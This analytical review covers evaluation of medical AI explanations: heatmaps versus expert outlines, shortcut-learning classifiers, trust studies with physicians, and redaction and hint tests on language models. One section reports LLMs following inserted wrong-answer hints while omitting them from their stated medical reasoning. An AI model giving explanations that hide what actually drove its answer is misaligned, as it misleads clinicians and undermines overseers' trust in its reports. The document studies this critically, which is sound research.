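Even if a model is accurate on average, an expert may not be able to tell from an explanation's plausibility whether the model is wrong about a particular patient. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* cites evidence from MRI classifiers that graded brain tumours with about 89% accuracy and classified knee lesions with about 70%. Heatmaps for right and wrong predictions did not differ significantly in plausibility. On another measure, also for brain tumours, a heatmap's plausibility had a correlation of 0.3–0.4 with the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the link may be weak rather than absent. The trials of decision quality below bear on how much harm this does.

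High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the right causes if a shortcut works just as well on the test data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment's label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. As this percentage increased, the classifiers' accuracy rose on test images with the same pattern and fell on images with random shortcuts. When they tested a standard classifier on the garment alone and on the square alone, it did better with the square, even if the square had matched only half of the training labels. On an ordinary accuracy test, the models that relied most on the shortcut would have scored highest. Medical classifiers have learned similar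 shortcuts from hospital images, as the clinical cases below show.

An accurate model can also rely on a few good reasons while its explanation lists many. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested whether the medical concepts that language models cited for their answers had driven those answers. Only 19% of the cited symptoms had, and only 32% of the concepts in anatomy, the best category. In one case the model cited heart defects, DiGeorge syndrome (a genetic disorder) and an underactive parathyroid gland, all of which drove its answer. It also cited unusual physical features present from birth and the mother's substance use, which did not affect the answer. A doctor could not tell from that list which items the model had used.

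The remaining premise is that a different mechanism would have produced a different explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that an expert's prior knowledge is independent of the model, so comparing an explanation with it can't provide useful information about the model's mechanism. This goes too far, because the explanation may well depend on the model, but someone has to show that it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper on systems that describe a model's internal activity in words, argues more generally that a check must be able to refute the explanation, because otherwise it will confirm almost anything.

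The randomisation tests showed that some heatmap methods do not meet this demand because their heatmaps barely depend on the model. Dembinsky and colleagues found that training can also weaken the link. Their training methods that rewarded a classifier for keeping its heatmap on the garment raised the share of heat there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the garment raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the heatmaps less.

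An expert might not notice that training has changed a classifier's heatmaps more than it has changed the classifier. When a classifier was trained with the most reliable corner square, a combination of the training methods made it more accurate on random cues and less reliant on the square, and made its heatmaps much more likely to highlight the garment. But the heatmaps did worse on a test related to the deletion test. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this to mean that the heatmaps had shifted towards the garment more than the classifier had.

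### When approval is evidence

Suppose that an explanation is as likely to be faithful as not before anyone looks at it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that it is faithful once an expert has approved of it:

$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(A \mid F) + P(A \mid U)}$$

Here F means that the explanation is faithful, U that it is unfaithful and A that the expert approves. If faithful and unfaithful explanations are equally likely at the start, and the expert approves 90% of faithful ones and 80% of unfaithful ones, the probability that an approved explanation is faithful is 0.9/1.7, or about 53%. The table adds two other cases with the same starting odds. The figures in all three cases are invented.

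| Faithful explanations that look right | Unfaithful explanations that look right | Chance of faithfulness after approval | Chance of faithfulness after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% | 71% |

The top row fits a method that tends to highlight the lungs whatever the classifier is doing. Approval is then almost no evidence of faithfulness, but an objection is stronger evidence against it, lowering the probability that the explanation is faithful from 50% to 33%. In the middle row, unfaithful explanations usually look wrong, so the same expert's judgment is strong evidence.

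In the bottom row, half of the models use a shortcut. A faithful explanation of such a model looks wrong to experts, so they approve only half of the faithful explanations, and the explanations they approve are now more likely to be unfaithful. The first column therefore depends on whether models rely on the right causes, and the second on whether an explanation would have changed if the model had relied on the wrong ones.

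Ten independent approvals at the top row's rates would raise the probability to 76%, but approvals of ten heatmaps from one method and one classifier aren't independent. If the method always highlights the lungs, approvals after the first add no evidence. Selection can make approval even weaker evidence. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, researchers commonly evaluate explanations by showing a few reasonable-looking examples, which may be cherry-picked. If a team shows experts only its best-looking heatmaps, the first two columns both approach 100%.

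A developer could estimate the second column by mixing in explanations from randomised models, or from models with a planted shortcut, and asking experts to judge the whole set without telling them which is which. Without that estimate, a report that "nine out of ten radiologists approved" provides only half of what the calculation needs.

### Doctors with a faithfulness score in front of them

Experts who can't test an explanation could still use someone else's test result. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) examined whether experts do this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a study of 22 doctors and 22 computer science students. They recruited the doctors by emailing the staff of an eye and ear hospital and the radiologists of a general hospital.

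Participants first classified an image themselves. They then saw an explanation of a model's answer and chose whether to recommend the model, and Han and colleagues scored that choice from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). The explanation consisted of a highlighted region, which either covered the relevant part of the image or missed it, and a faithfulness score. The faithfulness score is the proportion of slightly altered inputs on which the simple model behind the explanation gives the same or nearly the same output as the model being explained. Participants received instructions on how to read this score, and its values were extreme, such as 0.05 or 0.95. The study used no real models. Han and colleagues drew the highlights in Adobe Illustrator, assigned the faithfulness scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate and that each image came with a different model.

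Three tasks separated knowledge of the subject from profession. In the first, telling male monarch butterflies from females, only the students got a lesson. In the second, telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, both groups got one. Neither group got a lesson for the third, telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, so only the doctors had relevant training. The table shows how much average trust rose with a better-placed highlight or a higher score.

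| Group and task | Right rather than wrong region, high score | Right rather than wrong region, low score | High rather than low score, right region | High rather than low score, wrong region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Students, butterfly sex (taught) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (untaught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

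\* Statistically significant after correction for 36 tests.

Doctors trusted the X-ray models far more when the highlight was in the right place, even with the faithfulness score on display. This is sensible when the score is high, because a highlight in the wrong place then means the model probably relies on the wrong thing and should be rejected. When the score is low, the highlight reveals almost nothing about the model, so its position shouldn't matter, but it still changed the doctors' trust by 1.11 points. Students who had learned about butterflies made the same mistake, and so did both groups on monarchs and viceroys. Doctors who knew nothing about butterflies didn't, so the cause seems to be knowledge of the subject rather than anything specific to medicine.

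Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on domain agreement and laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence about experts is stronger, though a high faithfulness score raised doctors' trust by 0.82 points when the highlight was in the right place (p = 0.0026, just short of significance after the correction). The claim about laypeople rests mainly on doctors judging butterflies. Students' trust in the X-ray models wasn't significantly related to either factor, although one student reported using the score "because I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct".

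The paper misprints its significance threshold as 0.0001, and the revised version of December 2023 repeats the error. Dividing 0.05 by 36 tests gives 0.0014, and the analysis evidently used that figure, because the results marked as significant have p-values as high as 0.00077. The 1.11-point effect has a p-value of about 0.00025, so it would not be significant at the printed threshold.

Han and colleagues also filtered the participants, which left 17 doctors and 18 students for the X-rays. They kept only experts who had classified all four images correctly. This is reasonable in a study of people who know the subject, but the result may not hold for doctors who are less sure of their readings. As printed, the rule for laypeople was to keep those who had got all four wrong. Someone guessing between two options would get all four wrong one time in 16, so it is very unlikely that 18 of 22 students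 met that rule. More likely, the rule removed laypeople who had got all four right.

The sample is small, and each combination of highlight and score appeared on only one image per task, so an odd X-ray could have shifted an average. One doctor wrote that seeing the heatmaps was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score. Doctors may have discounted the score because they were biased in favour of their own knowledge, as Han and colleagues suspect, or because they were reasonably cautious about an unfamiliar statistic for an imaginary model. The problem would probably be worse with a real product, since few come with a faithfulness score.

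### Readers who judge faithfulness for themselves

In the master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to rate faithfulness without such a score. The abstract calls them "human users" and mentions no expertise. They rated 100 hate-speech classifications, each in four versions. One version gave only the classifier's label. The other three added an explanation written by a GPT language model, and one of these also included Shapley values for each word. Their faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with measured faithfulness (below 0.03).

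However, the measure's name is misleading. Aziz took it from HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators highlighted the words that justified their own decisions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists comparison with those highlights as a test of plausibility. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that readers' ratings didn't track how well the explanations agreed with other people's reasons. It doesn't show whether the ratings would have tracked what the classifier used. Another result, which doesn't depend on the highlights, is that readers' trust when the classification was wrong stayed at 96–98% of its level for correct classifications.

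Specialists have done no better at a similar task. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, clinicians compared explanations based on the paper's autoencoder features with explanations based on Integrated Gradients. They preferred the autoencoder version for its clinical concepts and practical use, but their votes on faithfulness were nearly tied and agreed no better than chance. There was probably a difference to detect, because the autoencoder had done better on four of the five models in tests that removed important events from patients' records. A language model had written up both kinds of evidence, and the paper warns that such a model knows enough medicine to write a fluent explanation from any source. That would increase the share of unfaithful explanations that look right.

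Clinicians can nevertheless distrust an explanation that they find attractive. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026), in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, showed four intensive care physicians a mock-up of a system that recommends ventilator settings. One screen explained the recommendation with simple if-then rules or a decision tree, which only approximated the system's calculation. Three physicians rated this explanation easy to understand and visually appealing, and the fourth gave no answer. All four rated it unsuitable for clinical work and wanted it removed, and one wrote that it gave "false security." They feared that it would make the system look simpler than it was and that inexperienced staff might learn unvalidated rules.

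These physicians distinguished between approving of an explanation and judging it faithful, which Han and colleagues' results might suggest is rare. But they had unusual knowledge, because they had worked as clinical experts on the project behind the system. They could compare the rules with what they knew about the system as well as about lungs. They also reached their view in a group discussion of invented data, with no working model, so the study can't show whether they would have recognised an unfaithful rule among faithful ones. Most of them strongly approved of another screen that ranked the inputs by importance, although such rankings can be just as unfaithful. Jung and colleagues didn't show the rules to the nurses, who knew less about the system and might have reacted differently.

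### Whether to choose explanations by plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that developers shouldn't use plausibility to select or train explanation methods, even when the methods are already reasonably faithful. One reason it gives is that people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. Suppose a classifier identifies a bee by the flower it is sitting on. A heatmap over the flower would puzzle a reader, but adding a caption that names the flower would let the reader understand what the classifier did and see that it is a poor way to recognise bees. A developer who selects for plausibility would reject that explanation.

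The paper also uses a causal diagram to argue that, for any explanation, plausibility and faithfulness are independent, because plausibility comes from comparing the explanation with human knowledge and faithfulness from comparing it with the model. This holds only if human knowledge and the model have no common source, which is doubtful for a classifier that learned from radiologists' labels. If the radiologists and the classifier both learned from the same disease, an explanation that agrees with what radiologists know is somewhat more likely to agree with the model. The argument from approval relies on this connection, and is only as strong as the claim that accurate models use the true causes.

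The strongest part of the case is about decisions. Suppose a doctor either accepts the model's answer or gives their own, and accepts more often when the explanation is plausible. The paper proves that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, the two together can't be more accurate than the better of them alone. If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and the doctor accepts half of the model's answers at random, the pair is right 85% of the time. To do better than the model alone, the doctor has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and their errors are unrelated, the pair is right about 94% of the time. Making every explanation more plausible doesn't help the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones, because it makes the wrong answers more persuasive too.

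The paper's data are consistent with this view but don't prove it. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each graded tumours on 25 scans, the average plausibility rating was 6.5 out of 10 when the surgeon's final decision matched the model's and 3.8 when it didn't. Some surgeons would have agreed with the model anyway, so the gap overstates how much the explanations persuaded them, by an unknown amount. The paper also found that, of 16 heatmap methods, those with higher average plausibility gave more plausible explanations for wrong predictions. This follows almost automatically, because all the methods explained the same predictions and a method rated higher overall will usually be rated higher on the wrong ones.

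Defenders of plausibility often argue from the reader's needs. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) holds that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible and intelligible to be useful. The example of the bee and the flower seems to refute this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps plausibility as one of several requirements because it helps people to accept and interpret explanations. But making an explanation easier to accept is an advantage only if the explanation deserves to be accepted.

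A better reply is that plausibility is useful once other tests have established faithfulness. An expert who judges the explanation is then also judging the model. An engineer can prove that a classifier depends on a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray, but it takes someone who knows X-rays to say that the letter has nothing to do with pneumonia. The critics of plausibility accept much of this. Their paper recommends using plausibility to catch wrong predictions and biased features, and judging an explanation method by how well its plausibility tracks them. The critics also allow that training a model for plausible explanations may teach it better features, but Dembinsky and colleagues give a reason to be careful about this. In the clothing experiments, that kind of training improved the heatmaps much more than the classifier.

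Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest another use, in which a doctor treats a language model's written explanation as an argument to weigh on its merits. If the explanation cites a patient's high potassium, the doctor can check the blood test whether or not the potassium influenced the model. They also insist that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion unless the doctor acts on the blood test alone and doesn't trust the model more because its explanation mentioned the potassium.

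## Clinicians: medical images and written medical reasoning

When clinicians take a sensible explanation as evidence about a model, they assume that an accurate medical model relies on the same things they do. Researchers have tested this assumption on classifiers that read medical images and on language models that explain their diagnoses in writing. They have found accurate models of both kinds that relied on something else, though some of the best-known figures are weaker evidence of this than they look.

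### Heatmaps against experts' outlines

Some heatmaps match experts' outlines closely. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM heatmaps with radiologists' outlines on 912 lung scans and found an average intersection over union of 0.72. The score in the pointing game, which checks whether the hottest pixel falls inside the outline, was 0.91, so that pixel fell outside on roughly 80 scans. Yet when three radiologists reviewed the heatmaps by eye, they found only three to five lesions that they thought the heatmap had missed or barely marked. People probably accept a red patch that covers the lesion and spills over its edge, even if its hottest pixel lies outside the outline.

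Agreement was much lower on a public set of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others independently outlined the same images to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM did best of seven heatmap methods, but it scored 24% lower than the second group of radiologists on overlap and 29% lower on the pointing game. It did worst on small and irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower. For consolidation, a diffuse clouding of the lung, its overlap was more than double that of the second group. Experts may disagree about where the clouding ends, which would make the outline a poor reference for any method.

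A low score could mean that the classifier used the wrong part of the image or that the heatmap misplaced the part it used. For example, the chest X-ray classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.97 (the chance that it ranks an image with a device above one without). Yet the heatmap's hottest pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. The classifier may have recognised intensive care patients by other signs, such as their posture, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse to follow a thin tube.

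A heatmap can get a low overlap score just because it is coarse. Grad-CAM builds its map from a late layer of the network, where one cell often covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. If a nodule of 8 by 8 pixels sits inside one block and the heatmap highlights the whole block, the overlap is 64/1,024, or 0.06, even if the classifier used only the nodule. To tell an error in the heatmap from an error in the classifier, a tester has to change the image, for example by blanking the nodule and then the rest of the block, and see how the classifier's output changes.

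The choice of images to score also matters. *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, asked clinicians to review 100 heatmaps, all from images that the classifier had got right. The clinicians gave an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but they noticed heat on an artefact in 9% of the heatmaps. These heatmaps are the most interesting in the set, because either the classifier used the artefact as a shortcut to the correct answer or Grad-CAM highlighted an artefact that the classifier didn't use. The average score hides these cases, and the review can't show which explanation is right for each one.

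### Two dermatologists and 100 melanomas

Outlines show only where a lesion is. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) tried to compare heatmaps with what dermatologists look for inside the lesion. They used asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour, which are three parts of the standard checklist for melanoma. Two dermatologists graded 100 melanomas that a classifier had identified correctly, then graded heatmaps from five methods without knowing which method produced each one.

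For asymmetry and border, they graded both the photograph and the heatmap from 0 to 2. Equal grades counted as total agreement, and grades one step apart as partial agreement. For colour, they judged directly how well the hot areas matched the abnormally coloured parts of the lesion.

| Method | Total agreement | Partial agreement | No agreement | Preference of each dermatologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
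| Grad-CAM | 40% | 54% | 6% | 1st, 2nd |
| Grad-CAM++ | 37% | 51% | 12% | 2nd, 1st |
| LIME | 36% | 54% | 10% | 5th, 4th |
| Eigen-CAM | 32% | 54% | 14% | 4th, 5th |
| Score-CAM | 30% | 54% | 15% | 3rd, 3rd |

The paper's headline figure for Grad-CAM is 93.6%, which combines total and partial agreement. Two grades chosen at random, with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, would match 33% of the time and be within one step of each other 78% of the time. This is only a rough baseline, because real grades aren't spread so evenly, but all five methods had total agreement on the border in just 33–39% of cases.

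Some of the agreement also came from the shapes each method draws on the image. LIME, which divides the image into patches and tests how the output depends on them, had the highest total agreement on asymmetry (57.5%). Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues point out that a patchwork can hardly be symmetrical and that most melanomas are asymmetrical too, so the two would often match regardless of which features the classifier had used. Eigen-CAM tended to place a large rectangle over the whole lesion, which covered any abnormal colours. It had the highest total agreement on colour, but both dermatologists ranked it in their bottom two.

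Even with better grading, an asymmetrical heatmap wouldn't show that the classifier responded to asymmetry, because a classifier that responded to one dark spot near the edge would also produce an asymmetrical map. Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues accept that they couldn't establish whether the methods picked out the same features as the dermatologists. They had cut out each lesion before classification, which left little background for the heatmaps to highlight. Because every image was a correctly identified melanoma, the study can't show whether the maps look equally convincing when the classifier mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma.

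### Accurate classifiers that used shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported classifiers that detected the disease on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy. They often took the COVID-19 images from one source and the comparison images from another, so anything that differed between the sources could predict the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers on data collected this way. The classifiers did extremely well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from other hospitals.

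Heatmaps helped to explain why. Besides the lungs, they highlighted the edges of the image, the area around the shoulders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped these letters between images, and the classifier's output shifted, which is direct evidence that it depended on them.

Testing a model at a second hospital, the usual safeguard, reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts may also work in new hospitals. For instance, very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, which changes the look of the image in much the same way everywhere. Nor does a drop in performance prove that a model used a shortcut. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, describe work on 5,478 prostate scans from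 13 European centres, in which models trained on one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC on scans from another. The models may have relied on a scanner's quirks, or they may have relied on the right signs but detected them less reliably in unfamiliar images.

Side markers are easy to see once a heatmap highlights them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artefacts in training images, including hand X-rays that doctors use to judge how mature a child's bones are. The artefacts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They confirmed that the models relied on the artefacts, then examined whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations included heatmaps, scores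 for human-named concepts and lists of influential training images.

None of these did so reliably, and the blur was especially hard to detect. A heatmap can only show where in the image the model is sensitive, and blur has no specific location. Someone who sees heat spread over the background may not think of blur, because many other things could cause the same pattern. Heatmaps also highlighted artefacts in models that didn't depend on them. So heatmaps are better for checking a suspected shortcut than for showing that none exists, and even when a heatmap supports the suspicion, a follow-up test like the marker swap is needed.

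Expert review is seriously limited because some shortcuts don't appear as objects in the image. A radiologist can reject a side marker on sight, but nobody can do the same with a shortcut such as colour balance or image sharpness.

### Counterfactual images and physicians

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later made better use of experts in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (2023). They audited five classifiers that predict whether a photograph of skin shows melanoma. For each classifier, a generative model altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted likelihood of malignancy. The pictures in each pair were as similar as the generator could make them, apart from changes that affected the classifier's output. Dermatologists then described the differences between them.

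They found that the classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion, and to others with no clear medical meaning, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance affects every pixel, so a heatmap would have had trouble revealing it, but a dermatologist who sees a picture beside a pinker copy can identify the difference at once.

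In this audit, the classifier's output had already changed, so something in the picture must have changed it. The dermatologists had to identify what that was and judge whether it made medical sense, rather than say whether they approved of an explanation. This task uses their knowledge of skin and doesn't require them to guess how the model works. It also makes it much harder for a classifier to pass the audit just because its explanations look good.

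The method still has a weakness, because the generator may change features that the classifier doesn't use. If darker lesions tend to appear on redder skin in the training photographs, a generator that darkens the lesion may also redden the skin, even if the classifier responds only to the lesion. Each difference that the physicians name is therefore a hypothesis, which an engineer should test by changing that feature alone and running the classifier again.

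### Separate scores for plausibility and fidelity

*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework by US Food and Drug Administration staff (who don't speak for the agency in it), proposes that developers report both standards on a scorecard. The scorecard has four criteria: consistency (the explanation stays much the same after small changes to the image), plausibility (domain agreement), fidelity and usefulness. In one example, a classifier tells sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting that text would score badly on plausibility but could still score well on fidelity.

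The researchers tried the first three criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because they had generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two heatmap methods on a lesion detector. Eigen-CAM shows the dominant pattern of activity in the network, and Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each affects the output. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions better and scored higher on fidelity. Randomising the network disrupted both methods' heatmaps, but masking the hottest region of the image lowered the detector's accuracy only when Ablation-CAM had picked the region. A developer who had run only the randomisation test might have passed both methods.

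The framework is wrong to recommend testing plausibility first and then testing fidelity only for the explanations that pass. The heatmap over the printed patient information would fail the plausibility test, so the developer might discard it before anyone found out that it was accurate and that the classifier was broken. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

The second fault is that the researchers misinterpret one of their examples. When they removed the hottest region of an image, the heatmap changed a great deal but the detector's prediction stayed the same. They count this as a sign of higher fidelity because the heatmap was sensitive to the removal. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap, since the prediction evidently didn't depend on that region, unless the detector could use other evidence elsewhere in the image. The paper also sets no pass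 marks, leaving developers to justify their own for each use.

### Explanations that cite tests nobody ran

Some medical systems turn numerical attributions into prose. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) examined such a system for predicting which patients with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. A full assessment includes expensive or unpleasant tests, such as a brain scan for amyloid protein and a sample of spinal fluid, and many patients haven't had all of them. The model needs a complete set of inputs, so developers fill in the missing results, for example with the average value from other patients.

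The attribution method then treats the filled-in value like any other input. Suppose it gives cognitive tests +0.10, an MRI scan +0.06 and an amyloid scan +0.04, but the patient never had the amyloid scan. The share of the explanation that rests on a missing test is 0.04/0.20, or 20%. Kamalov took 307 patients with complete records, hid various combinations of four costly tests and measured this share under five ways of handling missing data. The average share ranged from 12% to 23% across the five, and rose to 28–45% when all four tests were missing.

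Kamalov calls this unfaithful. More precisely, the explanation may be accurate about the model's arithmetic but false about the patient, since the filled-in number did enter the model and may have changed its output. Either way, a neurologist would find the explanation reasonable, because amyloid is a textbook sign of Alzheimer's disease, and would learn only from the patient's file that nobody had done the scan.

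Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports from these attributions. Without special instructions, the three open-weight models mentioned that a test was missing in only 48% of cases. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88% and made reports about twenty times less likely to cite a missing test as evidence. The reports were less reliable about whether a missing result would materially change the prediction. Kamalov checked this by restoring the hidden results, and the reports were right in only 27–41% of cases. An automatic check against the prediction model raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. So a clinician shouldn't rely on such a report to decide whether to order a spinal tap unless its claims have been checked against the prediction model.

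### Redacting the evidence in exam questions

In Kamalov's system, one model makes the prediction and another writes the explanation. A language model that answers medical questions does both, and its explanations raise the same doubts. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to give an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and support every step with words copied from the question. The researchers then blanked out the words cited for one step and asked the question again. The answer changed for only 10–12% of steps.

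They conclude that the models' stated reasons often don't drive their answers. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it removes a phrase from the question rather than a step from the model's reasoning, and the same information can remain elsewhere in the question. In the paper's example, a baby with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and white blood cells full of microbes has a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. One redaction removes the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that the baby has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections.

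Even completely removing a finding may not change the model's answer, because the findings can be redundant. If any two of the baby's three findings are enough for the model, redacting them one at a time never changes the answer, and an accurate explanation that cites all three scores zero. A good physician who listed three reasons for a diagnosis would often get the same score. The review in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes this point, and Afolabi and colleagues themselves say that single-step redaction gives a lower bound on causal influence.

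The test also overestimates how often the redacted words mattered, because it counts every changed answer as proof that they did, and answers can change by chance or after trivial edits. In a separate experiment on the same questions, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 80% to 97% when the researchers rearranged the answer options and the worked examples in the prompt. Nobody has measured how much this instability raises the 10–12% figure or how much overlap between findings lowers it.

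The paper argues that removing steps helped the models more often than it harmed them, which would be strange if the steps were real reasons. Its own numbers don't support this. It compares the share of right answers that removing steps spoiled with the share of wrong answers that it corrected. The models had far more right answers than wrong ones, so a smaller share spoiled can still mean more answers spoiled than corrected.

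| Model | Right at first, of 100 | Redactions that spoiled a right answer | Redactions that corrected a wrong answer | Expected change in questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | −2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14% | −8 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89 | 9% | 22% | −6 |

ChatGPT-5 lost 5% of the 92 questions it had answered correctly (4.6 questions) and gained 31% of the 8 it had answered wrongly (2.5 questions), a net loss of about 2. The last column gives the same calculation for each model, and the results closely match the drops in accuracy in the paper's table (2, 8 and 5 points). Removing evidence harmed the models overall, as expected if they used some of it. The high correction rates come from the 8 to 14 questions that each model got wrong, where it may have been undecided and any edit could have changed its answer.

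### A second study of cited concepts

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, the September 2026 study, used a similar test on a larger scale, with six other models and 150 questions. The researchers removed the mentions of one cited concept at a time. This changed the answer for 23% of the concepts overall, and for 19–32% depending on their category. Medical training made no obvious difference. The figures were 23% and 28% for two models specialised in medicine, and the highest was 33%, for DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model.

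The paper found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). It suggests that models reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Question difficulty could also explain the result. A model is usually more confident on easy questions, which often contain several clues that each point to the answer, so losing one makes no difference. On a hard question, the model may be nearly tied between answers, so almost any edit can change its choice. This explanation fits the paper's other findings that removals changed the answer less often on easier questions, and less often where the model gave the same answer every time it was asked.

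The researchers also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers while their lists of concepts overlapped by only 9%. They therefore warn against treating two models' agreement as confirmation. However, when they asked a single model the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by just 3–14%. Either the models pick their reasons almost at random from a large set of suitable ones, or the overlap measure counts different wordings of one concept as different concepts. In the first case, a clinician who reads one list learns little about which concepts the model will cite next time, let alone which ones it used to reach its answer.

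It also isn't always clear what the researchers removed. In their worked example, the concepts that changed the answer include DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that the model inferred and that doesn't appear in the paper's summary of the case. If the question didn't mention it either, the researchers couldn't have deleted it.

Researchers could improve these tests by removing every mention of a finding, removing findings in pairs, and asking the unaltered question several times to see how often the answer changes anyway. They could also replace a finding instead of deleting it. Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 217 pairs of cases in maternal and child health, where the cases in each pair differ by one detail that changes the correct diagnosis. The benchmark tests whether models account for that detail. If researchers also collected the models' explanations, they could test whether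 the explanations cite the detail when it determines the model's answer.

### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues' third experiment is simpler and more convincing. They added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT-5 still chose it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. Since most of these answers differed from what the same model had chosen without the hint, the hint almost certainly caused them.

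A faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. Using a keyword search, the researchers found that ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it, while Claude did in 51% of the cases where the hint was wrong. The search can miss indirect mentions, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

Giving medical reasons for a wrong diagnosis while omitting the hint that produced it is harder to defend than following the hint, since a user who says that an answer is correct is usually trying to help. Redundancy weakens the redaction test but not this result, because here the researchers added a cause and saw the answer change. However, the experiment tested only one blunt kind of hint, on models from 2025. It didn't cover the subtler hints that doctors are more likely to give, such as a referral letter that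 already names a diagnosis.

### What the five physicians rated

The same paper's abstract describes its human evaluation as "physician assessments of explanation faithfulness". Five licensed physicians read the three models' replies to 30 medical questions posted on Reddit. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and potential harm, and flagged any invented facts and any errors that the reply had silently corrected.

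These criteria are reasonable, but they concern the reply's content, which a physician can judge from the post and the reply without knowing how the model produced the reply. A reply could earn full marks for consistency and accuracy even if a hint had determined it. The physicians also did not see the exam explanations from the other experiments. The prompt for the replies they read asked for concise answers with no unnecessary details, so many may have contained little explanation to assess.

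The tools that medical schools use to grade reasoning have the same limitation. According to Jiang and colleagues, they generally rely on the assumption that what a trainee writes is a meaningful account of how the trainee thought. This assumption is doubtful for people and more so for a language model. In their review, revised on 1 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues identified only one clinical study, by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested stated reasons by removing them. The review doesn't include *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*.

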